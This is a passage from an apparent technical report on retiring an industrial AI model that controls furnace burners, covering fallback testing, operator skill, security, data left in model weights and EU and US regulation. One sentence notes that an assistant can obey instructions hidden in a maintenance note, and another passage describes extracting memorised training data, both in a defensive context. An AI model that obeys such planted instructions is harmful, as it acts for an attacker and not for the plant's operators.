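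| Erase the devices | 1 week | Someone has signed for each disk by serial number |

During the 13 weeks, the network cannot send targets but stays on its server, so the works can bring it back within minutes. The trial lasts a full quarter because some reports and maintenance jobs run only once a quarter. The engineers should also review every limit they added to contain the network. A rule that lets the air fall by only 1 point a minute would now slow the fallback controller.

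### Finding what depends on the model

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. The paper draws on experience and doesn't report how common such programs are, but they could arise in many ways around a furnace.

A maintenance program might estimate burner wear from increases in the network's air target. When the network stops, the historian may keep repeating the last target. Because the target no longer rises, the program estimates no further wear and never schedules the inspection. An engineer can prevent this by setting the historian to mark the value as invalid.

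Alarm limits may also depend on the network. If it kept the exhaust oxygen very steady, someone may have narrowed the limits to match, in which case the fallback controller will set off the alarms repeatedly. The works' emission model may depend on the network too, because its training data came from a furnace that the network was running. The fallback controller uses more air, which could take the readings outside the emission model's operating envelope, so the works might have to retest that model before removing the network.

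Engineers can find most of the programs that read the model's targets by checking the historian's settings and a few weeks of network traffic, but they won't find a planner who copies the air target into a spreadsheet every month. Office technicians find such people with a "scream test", in which they switch something off and wait for complaints. On a furnace, the engineers should first do this for an hour with a full crew present, then for a day and then for a week. Even the 13-week trial would miss a spreadsheet that someone opens once a year, which is one reason to make sure the archive works.

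### A furnace run too close to its limits

The most serious dependence may not involve any program that reads the network's output. Suppose the flame leaves unburnt gas whenever exhaust oxygen falls below 1 per cent. The engineers want readings below that to be rare, so they keep the average three standard deviations above it:

lowest oxygen target = 1 + 3 × standard deviation

The fallback controller holds oxygen with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so its target is 2.8 per cent. The network reduces the deviation to 0.2 points, which allows a target of 1.6 per cent. Less excess air then goes up the stack, which accounts for part of the network's gas savings. Over the years, the engineers lower the target to 1.6 per cent and everyone comes to regard it as normal.

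If an operator now switches the network off and leaves the target alone, average oxygen is only one of the fallback controller's standard deviations above the 1 per cent limit. Assuming a bell curve, 16 per cent of readings fall below the limit, compared with about one in 740 before. The fallback controller works exactly as it did when the engineers approved it, but the furnace now runs too close to the limit for that controller to keep oxygen reliably above it.

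The immediate fix is to make the switch to the fallback controller automatically raise the oxygen target to 2.8. The engineers should also retest the fallback controller after every change to a target, not only when they plan to remove the network. Other margins are harder to restore. If the sales office has promised customers more steel per week than the furnace can heat evenly without the network, removing it means renegotiating contracts or buying equipment.

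### Whether operators can still run the plant

The best measurements of lost skill come from aviation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

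Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. A pilot can fly acceptably and still be less precise than a colleague who practises more, so this result need not contradict Casner's finding that hand control survives.

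Comparable measurements from working process plants are hard to find. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an experienced operator who only monitors an automated process may have become inexperienced by the time it fails. In a laboratory study, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2012) had volunteers supervise a simulated life-support system with automated aids. After the help stopped, only the group with the most powerful aid had difficulty returning to manual work. When ransomware hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in March 2019, several plants switched to manual operation, and retired workers came back to help.

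Working with AI may make people worse at doing the same task without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

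Operators who join after a model is installed may never learn to do its task themselves. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than classmates without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

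How often people need to practise is less certain. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without use, the average person performed 1.4 standard deviations below their earlier level, which is worse than about 92 per cent of people at the end of training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

Regulators have set practice intervals by judging what is reasonable, without a measured optimum. US pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep a licence active. Operators also rehearse rare events every year or two, mostly in simulators.

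For the furnace, the weekly shift without the network would serve as practice as well as measurement. If four crews take turns, each gets 13 such shifts a year. The screen should hide the network's targets during these shifts so that operators can't copy them. Start-ups, failed sensors and flame failures are too rare or too dangerous to practise this way, so each crew should also rehearse them on the simulator, perhaps twice a year. The exercises should make operators work out what has gone wrong, because Casner's pilots had lost that ability. If a plant starts this training only when it decides to remove the model, there may be nobody left who can teach it.

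### Why an unused model is still a risk

Suppose the works stops after the trial and leaves the server running. The server still has permission to write gas and air targets to the level 1 controllers, and its contractor still has a remote login. Nobody installs patches or reads the logs any more, so an intruder could reach the burner controls unnoticed.

In May 2021 attackers used the password to an old remote-access account to get into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The account should no longer have been in use. The company shut the pipeline down for five days.

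An unused program can also start again by accident. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital began trading with new software that it had installed on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Orders sent to that server set the function off, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. At the steel works, a new engineer might switch the burner network back on during a busy night, years after the company changed the burners.

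### What the weights still contain

*Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises owners to treat a model as a representation of its training data when they dispose of it. In membership inference, someone who has a record can judge whether it was in the training data by how well the model fits it, because models often fit the records they were trained on better than others. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs what typical training data looked like by searching for inputs that produce a chosen output.

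A competitor with the burner network could learn how the works heats each product without seeing the individual records, by feeding the network different steel sizes and reading off the gas and air settings. The scaling file also lists the average of each reading. The network can't contain much of its archive, because its 6,786 weights take up only 27 kilobytes, while ten years of its 38 readings, recorded once a minute, fill about 800 megabytes.

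A language model can repeat its training text word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers. An assistant that the plant fine-tuned on maintenance notes might also repeat those notes word for word.

Erasing the server leaves copies of the model in the backups, on the test computer and on the spare server, along with any the contractor kept. Ordinary deletion only marks disk space as free, and overwriting a file on a solid-state drive may miss older copies because the drive moves data around internally. Technicians should use the drive's own secure-erase command or destroy the drive. For a hosted model, the plant needs a contract that requires the supplier to delete the plant's fine-tuned version.

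The works also has a good reason to keep one copy. NCSC advises owners to consider for how long they might be required to explain actions they took because of a model, and whether they would need its logs, weights or training data to do so. If the burner network played a part in an accident, investigators would want all of these. One encrypted copy, stored offline with an owner and a deletion date, satisfies both needs.

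### What standards ask for

IEC 61508, the safety standard, makes decommissioning the last phase of a system's life cycle. Before the work starts, the owner has to analyse how it will affect safety systems, including those of neighbouring equipment, and get the work authorised. The burner network isn't a safety system, but removing it could make the safety system act more often, which this analysis would reveal.

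The other documents give less detail on method. Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should keep an inventory of AI systems and have procedures for phasing them out without adding risk. NIST is revising the framework, according to NIST's *Govern*. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose a version for critical infrastructure that would cover industrial control systems.

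The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. The government added the principle on end of life only after a public consultation, according to its response to that consultation. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223. An organisation that decommissions a model must involve whoever is responsible for the data and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". It must also securely dispose of the model and training data if it transfers them to someone else, so a mill that sells its furnace with the model installed may need to securely dispose of any copies it still holds.

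ETSI doesn't define "applicable", so the works could keep an archive and still comply. The standard's earlier requirement that organisations list their AI assets and interdependencies is more useful, because an owner who had kept such a list from the start could skip much of the four-week search. None of the three AI documents requires a test of the fallback controller or the operators, so a plant could follow them all and still be unable to run without its model.

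### Two railways with old controls

Owners often keep control equipment long after its planned life because removing it is expensive. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) installed its subway's automatic train control in 1998, expecting it to last 20 to 25 years. SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project* says the software still runs on floppy disks, and Trains' *San Francisco Muni to replace floppy-disk train control system* (2024) reports that staff load them each morning. Manufacturers have stopped making some of the parts. The news site SFBay reports that the agency has asked other railways for spares and searched for them on eBay.

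SFMTA began planning a replacement in 2018 and approved a $212 million contract with Hitachi Rail in October 2024. Another $114 million pays for support afterwards, and the whole project will cost $700 million, according to the journalist Jerold Chinn. At the time, officials expected to finish by the end of 2032, but SFMTA now predicts 2034. It plans to start replacing the subway equipment in 2028, when the old system will be 30 years old.

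SFMTA says it will install the new train control system beside the old one and temporarily keep the old one as a backup. But the new system should raise the subway's capacity from 30 to 40 trains an hour, according to *Train Control Upgrade Project Phase 1* (2025). Once the timetable includes those extra trains, the old system can no longer run the full service, just as the fallback controller can no longer hold the furnace at 1.6 per cent oxygen.

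New York has waited much longer to replace its subway signals. Metro Magazine's *New York MTA Launches Historic $1.9B Signal, Track Modernization Project* (2026) reports that some signals on the A and C lines are nearly a century old, and that the transit authority launched a $1.9 billion project in October 2026 to replace signals and track there. Because that price covers both, it doesn't show what the signals alone cost.

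Neither railway was replacing an AI model, and a plant shouldn't treat New York's signals as a reason to wait. A workshop can take apart an old mechanical relay, see how it works and make a new part, but nobody can do this with a failed AI processor. This is why the table sets the threshold for action at the last spare.

### A rule that forces removal

Most owners choose when to remove old equipment, but US federal agencies lost that choice for edge devices that their makers no longer support on 5 February 2026, when CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and NCSC, describes edge devices as those on a network's boundary that outsiders can reach, such as firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways. Hackers working for foreign governments use these devices to get into the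 better-protected systems behind them.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape With Sweeping Mandate* lists the deadlines, which work out as follows.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Install a supported software version, if there is one |
| 5 May 2026 | Report every device they have that is on CISA's list |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended, and list all others that have lost support or will within a year |
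| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a process that finds such devices and removes them before support ends |

CISA's earlier emergency directive on Cisco firewalls, *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices*, also ordered agencies to disconnect unsupported devices, but it responded to a particular attack. The new directive requires an agency to remove a device because its support has ended, even if nobody has found a flaw in it.

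The directive exempts operational technology (OT), so a federal power plant may keep its old controllers. This exemption is sensible because few plants could safely replace them in 18 months. But the directive probably covers a gateway in the plant's office network, which a contractor may use to maintain the burner network or operators may use to reach a hosted model. An agency that removes the gateway without checking how it is used could cut off a model it still needs.

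The directive does not bind private companies, though CISA and its partners strongly encourage them to follow it. The steel works should replace its unsupported gateways on a similar timetable. It could also apply the last duty in the table to its models by listing every model that will lose support within a year and naming the person who must replace or remove it before support ends.

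## Who must provide corrections, and for how long

An owner can plan a model's removal only if it knows when corrections will stop. Suppose a steel works in the EU buys a furnace on 1 March 2028 and wants to run it until at least 2053. The furnace builder includes a burner network that a small software company trained. Four EU laws, with different time limits, divide the duties among these three firms. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the security of connected products, the AI Act covers risky uses of AI, the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, and the Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people hurt by defective products.

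| Date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA reporting duties begin |
| 9 December 2026 | EU countries' new product liability laws are due |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as water supply |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the CRA applies |
| 1 March 2028 | The works buys the furnace |
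| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in products; matching rules for machinery are due |
| 1 March 2033 | Shortest normal CRA support period ends |
| 1 March 2038 | Ordinary product liability claims expire |
| 1 March 2043 | Support ends, if the builder has promised 15 years |
| 1 March 2053 | Claims for slow-developing injuries expire |

### The support period

Under the CRA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), a manufacturer must deal with its product's security flaws for a support period that it sets itself. The period must reflect how long people will use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's post, says the European Commission's final guidance treats five years as a minimum and expects longer support for products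 with longer lives.

The builder of a 40-year furnace can probably choose a support period shorter than 40 years, because it may consider more than the furnace's lifespan. It may also consider what competitors offer, how long the surrounding software will be available and how long other firms will support the main components. If the furnace's AI processor comes with a 15-year guarantee, the builder could probably justify 15 years of support. It has to record its reasons and, before the works buys the furnace, tell the works the month and year in which support ends. The Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product if market data suggest that manufacturers are choosing inadequate periods.

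The support period runs separately for each unit, according to OSADL (2026), an association for open-source software in industry. If the builder still offered 15 years, a sister mill that bought the same furnace in 2031 would have support until 2046.

The builder's duty also covers components. If the software company closes in 2034, the builder must still deal with security flaws in the burner network until 2043, even if it never obtained the training files. If a plant trains a network for its own use, the CRA doesn't require anyone to provide corrections because, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions, it doesn't cover equipment that a company makes and uses internally.

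Each security update must stay available for ten years after release or until support ends, whichever is later. The works could download an update released in 2029 until March 2043, and one released in February 2043 until February 2053. This helps a plant that has to rebuild a server, but the updates do not correct flaws discovered after their release.

A manufacturer may stop correcting an old software version early if customers can move to the latest one free of charge and without extra hardware or software costs. Schutzwerk reports that new hardware counts as an extra cost, while ordinary testing and configuration do not. A new burner network might therefore count as free even if the works takes 26 weeks to approve it. The works should settle in its contract whether half a year of trials on a live furnace counts as "ordinary" testing.

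In its draft guidance of March 2026 on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the European Commission gave the example of repairing an industrial controller whose communication chip fails after the manufacturer has stopped making it. A newer chip has to meet the CRA itself, but fitting it does not turn the old controller into a new product if the controller's purpose and security risk stay the same.

### Reports to the authorities

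Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attack has exploited a flaw in their product, and send details within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users, and send a final report within 14 days of a correction becoming available. These duties extend to products sold before December 2027, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) points out, so they cover industrial equipment already in service.

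The reporting duties also continue after the support period. In 2045 the furnace builder might have to report an attack that exploits a flaw it no longer has to correct. But according to Schutzwerk, a manufacturer doesn't have to report a published method of attack until it is reasonably certain that an attacker has used it on its product. The works therefore can't rely on these reports to learn of flaws before an attack.

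### Whether a misbehaving model has a vulnerability

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition covers an assistant's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a maintenance note, but not model drift caused by worn burners.

It is harder to say whether the burner network's fault in a nearly empty furnace counts as a vulnerability. An intruder might create the conditions that trigger it, but could do more damage directly. The software company could reasonably decide that it has no vulnerability to correct, in which case the CRA's longest-lasting obligation would not cover the plant's most worrying fault.

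Even a genuine vulnerability does not always require a patch. IBF Solutions writes that the decision depends on the risk, including how easily an attacker could use the flaw and what other protection exists. It also writes that manufacturers must generally deliver security updates separately from changes in function, where technically possible. Neural networks often don't allow this separation, because new weights can change security and function at the same time.

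Hosted models mostly fall outside the CRA. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, says software that users only reach remotely is generally not a covered product, unless the manufacturer of a product developed it, or had it developed, and the product needs it to perform a function. If the furnace builder's own cloud model sets the air targets, the model counts as part of the furnace. If the builder connects the operators' screen to another company's language model, it must choose that service carefully, but the service's owner can still retire the model on its usual schedule.

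### Which industrial AI is high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI inside a product is also high-risk if it is a safety component and certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess that product.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the definition of "safety component". It excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or quality control. But a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. The software company sells the burner network to save gas, but the network may well be a safety component because too little air can leave unburnt gas in the furnace.

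It is still probably not high-risk, because most industrial furnaces do not need an outside assessment. The table shows how one model could be high-risk while a similar one is not.

| Embedded model | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sets gas and air on a factory furnace | Not high-risk | The furnace needs no outside assessment |
| Self-learning model that shuts off the gas when a flame fails | High-risk, under machinery rules | It performs a safety function that needs outside assessment |
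| Model that closes a valve when pressure in a town's water mains becomes dangerous | High-risk | Safety component in water supply |
| Model that predicts wear in a spare pump | Not high-risk | A wrong prediction mainly delays maintenance |
| Language model that searches manuals | Usually not high-risk | It assists users, unless its failure would endanger someone |

### Duties after the sale

The supplier of the water-mains model must collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its life. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this monitoring by 2 September 2027. The supplier must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If the model does not comply with the Act, the supplier must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The supplier can therefore meet this duty by switching the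 model off, even if the water works loses a function it depends on.

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the supplier did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If the supplier described yearly retraining in advance, with its limits and tests, it can retrain within those limits without a new assessment. The Act expressly allows this for systems that keep learning in service.

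A company other than the original supplier that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. The July amendment requires the original supplier to help the new provider by handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. A waterworks could use this rule to bring in a new contractor, but the contractor would inherit the legal responsibility, which may deter small firms.

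### How the amendment treats machinery

The amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, along with quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list leaves out the Act's separate duties for companies that use AI.

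The works bought its furnace five months before that deadline, when the Machinery Regulation's original rules already applied. Those rules require outside assessment of safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. Operators must also be able to correct a machine with this kind of control system at all times. A model that keeps learning in service is clearly self-evolving, but the regulation is unclear about a model that was trained at the factory and has had fixed weights since. The question does not arise for the burner network because the separate safety system performs the safety function.

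The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until technical standards cover these points, manufacturers must assess risks using current technical knowledge.

The Machinery Regulation also has a general duty that covers hidden faults better than the CRA does. A manufacturer that learns its machine never met the safety requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it, with no end date. If the burner fault made the furnace unsafe from the start, the builder could still have this duty in 2045. Proving that the fault was there from the start might be difficult by then, because the builder has to keep its technical file for only ten years. The duty would not help if the network became inaccurate because the works changed its fuel.

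### Whether the AI Act rewards leaving a model alone

High-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's requirements begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. This seems to reward suppliers for not improving them. Suppose a water-mains model that went on sale in 2026 sometimes misses a slow rise in pressure. If its supplier redesigns it in 2029, the new version has to meet the full Act, but the Act adds no duties if the supplier leaves the model as it is.

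The European Union's amendment strengthens this incentive by applying the exemption to a whole type and model. A supplier that sold one copy before 2 December 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without certifying them. If the supplier redesigned the system, the Act would apply to both the update and future sales of the new version.

The AI Act's preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification, so a small correction should not end the exemption if it keeps the model's purpose and does not affect compliance. An output rule that closes the valve earlier would probably meet both conditions. Retraining is less certain to meet them because it can change every output. The supplier also can't count on arguing that it planned a change in the original assessment, because an exempt system may never have been assessed.

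The size of the supplier matters too. If full compliance cost $400,000, a supplier with 2,000 installations could recover this by charging $200 for each, while one with 40 would need to charge $10,000. The smaller supplier has a much stronger reason to add another output rule and put off a proper redesign.

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them, so a city's water department could lose the exemption while a private operator with the same model keeps it. Other laws still apply to both. The rule probably won't stop cheap, urgent repairs, but it discourages replacing an old model with a better one. Nobody can measure the effect yet because the requirements do not apply yet.

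### When someone is hurt

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a burst of flame injures a worker in 2035, the worker can claim against the furnace builder or the software company without proving negligence, but has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. Courts can consider how a model's ability to keep learning affected its safety.

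Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was needed for safety and within their control. This gives them a reason to correct models even where no law requires an update. If a manufacturer offered an update and the plant operator never installed it, the claim against the manufacturer would be weaker, and the operator might be liable for the delay under national law.

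Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue also expires ten years after the sale, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. For a furnace that runs for 30 years, the ordinary limit covers only the first third of its life. A worker burned in 2039 by a furnace sold in March 2028 would be too late to sue, because the right expired in March 2038.

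A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. The directive's preamble says that updates and continuous learning can count as substantial modifications, which gives suppliers another reason to avoid large changes to old models. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the works cannot use it to claim for a damaged furnace or lost production.

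### The United States and Britain

The United States has no general equivalent of the CRA, and its sector rules mostly place duties on plant owners. NERC's standard CIP-007 requires power companies to assess security patches but does not require suppliers to produce them. A mill that uses an emission model to show compliance must keep the model accurate even if its developer has gone out of business.

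Contracts therefore mostly determine who must provide corrections, and for how long. Under the sales code that most states have adopted, a buyer of goods normally has four years from delivery to sue over a broken warranty, even if the fault is still hidden. For a furnace delivered in March 2028, the period would end in March 2032 unless the warranty explicitly covered future performance. Courts may treat software differently, particularly when a supplier provides it as a service. Time limits on injury claims vary by state. Texas generally bars product liability claims 15 years after the sale, while some states have no such limit.

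Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires suppliers of equipment for use at work to pass on new information about serious risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. The Act sets no end date for this duty, which makes it unusually well suited to old equipment. A supplier that discovered the burner fault in 2050 might have to warn the mill, though not repair the network. Britain's newer law on connected products requires manufacturers to publish how long they will provide security updates, but it sets no minimum period and covers consumer products, not furnace controls.

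### Contract terms that fill the gap

The works has the most bargaining power before it buys.

| Term | What to ask for | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| Support length | Corrections to behaviour as well as security until 2053 | People who still understand the network |
| Notice | Two years before support ends, one day for a dangerous fault | An approved successor |
| Escrow | A neutral agent holds everything needed to retrain the network | The skill to use it |
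| Right to disable | The AI can be off while the rest of the furnace keeps its warranty | The gas saving |
| Third-party repair | Documentation, tools and permission for another firm to change the network | A firm willing to accept liability |
| Supplier insolvency | A lasting licence and release of the escrowed files | Anyone to do the supplier's work |

The support clause should define a fault by what the furnace does. For example, it could require a correction whenever the network sets the air more than 1 percentage point below an agreed safe value within its operating envelope. Otherwise the software company can say the network is working as trained. The clause should also specify who pays for approving the correction, since approval may cost more than retraining.

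Suppliers object that they can't price 25 years of work. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to keep an engineer and a test rig for the burner network. With 200 furnaces in service, each owner pays $1,000 a year. If only 20 furnaces remain in 2048, each owner pays $10,000 a year, still much less than the roughly $490,000 a year that a typical mill saves by using 5 per cent less gas. But the supplier can't know in 2028 how many customers will stay, and a mill should not expect it to bear that risk without payment. A fair contract could let the supplier end support early if it gives two years' notice and releases the files.

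Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the network's weights, training data, training program and test cases with an agent, who releases them if certain events occur. The main objection is confidentiality. A supplier that trained the network on records from several mills may have no right to give one mill the others' data. It could deposit the weights and that mill's own records, but engineers who retrained the network on those records alone might make it worse under conditions that only the other mills had recorded.

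Escrow deposits also go out of date. The escrow agent may hold version 3.1 of a network for 15 years while the furnace runs version 3.4. The contract should require a new deposit with every release, and an engineer should restore the network from the latest deposit each year and run the stored tests.

A supplier can easily grant the right to disable the AI if the furnace already has a fallback controller. Suppliers may reasonably resist promising the same output or fuel use without the AI, but they should promise that the furnace will still start, run and shut down safely. Disabling the AI must not require a login to the supplier's website, because the site may shut down while the furnace is still in use.

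Suppliers have a stronger case against third-party repair, because a contractor who retrains the network could introduce a fault that people then blame on the supplier. The parties can deal with this by recording the hash of each version and making whoever changed the weights responsible for the result. The works should also check whether the change makes the works or the contractor the legal manufacturer.

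If a manufacturer shuts down and can no longer meet its duties, the CRA requires it to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand, but not to find a successor. US bankruptcy law can let a customer keep using licensed software after the supplier's administrator abandons the contract, but it does not make anyone maintain it. Rules elsewhere vary, and some countries restrict contract clauses triggered only by insolvency. The works should therefore also have the escrow agent release the files if the supplier leaves a dangerous fault uncorrected for, say, 90 days. A failing supplier will often miss that deadline before it files for bankruptcy, while some of its engineers may still be available to hire.
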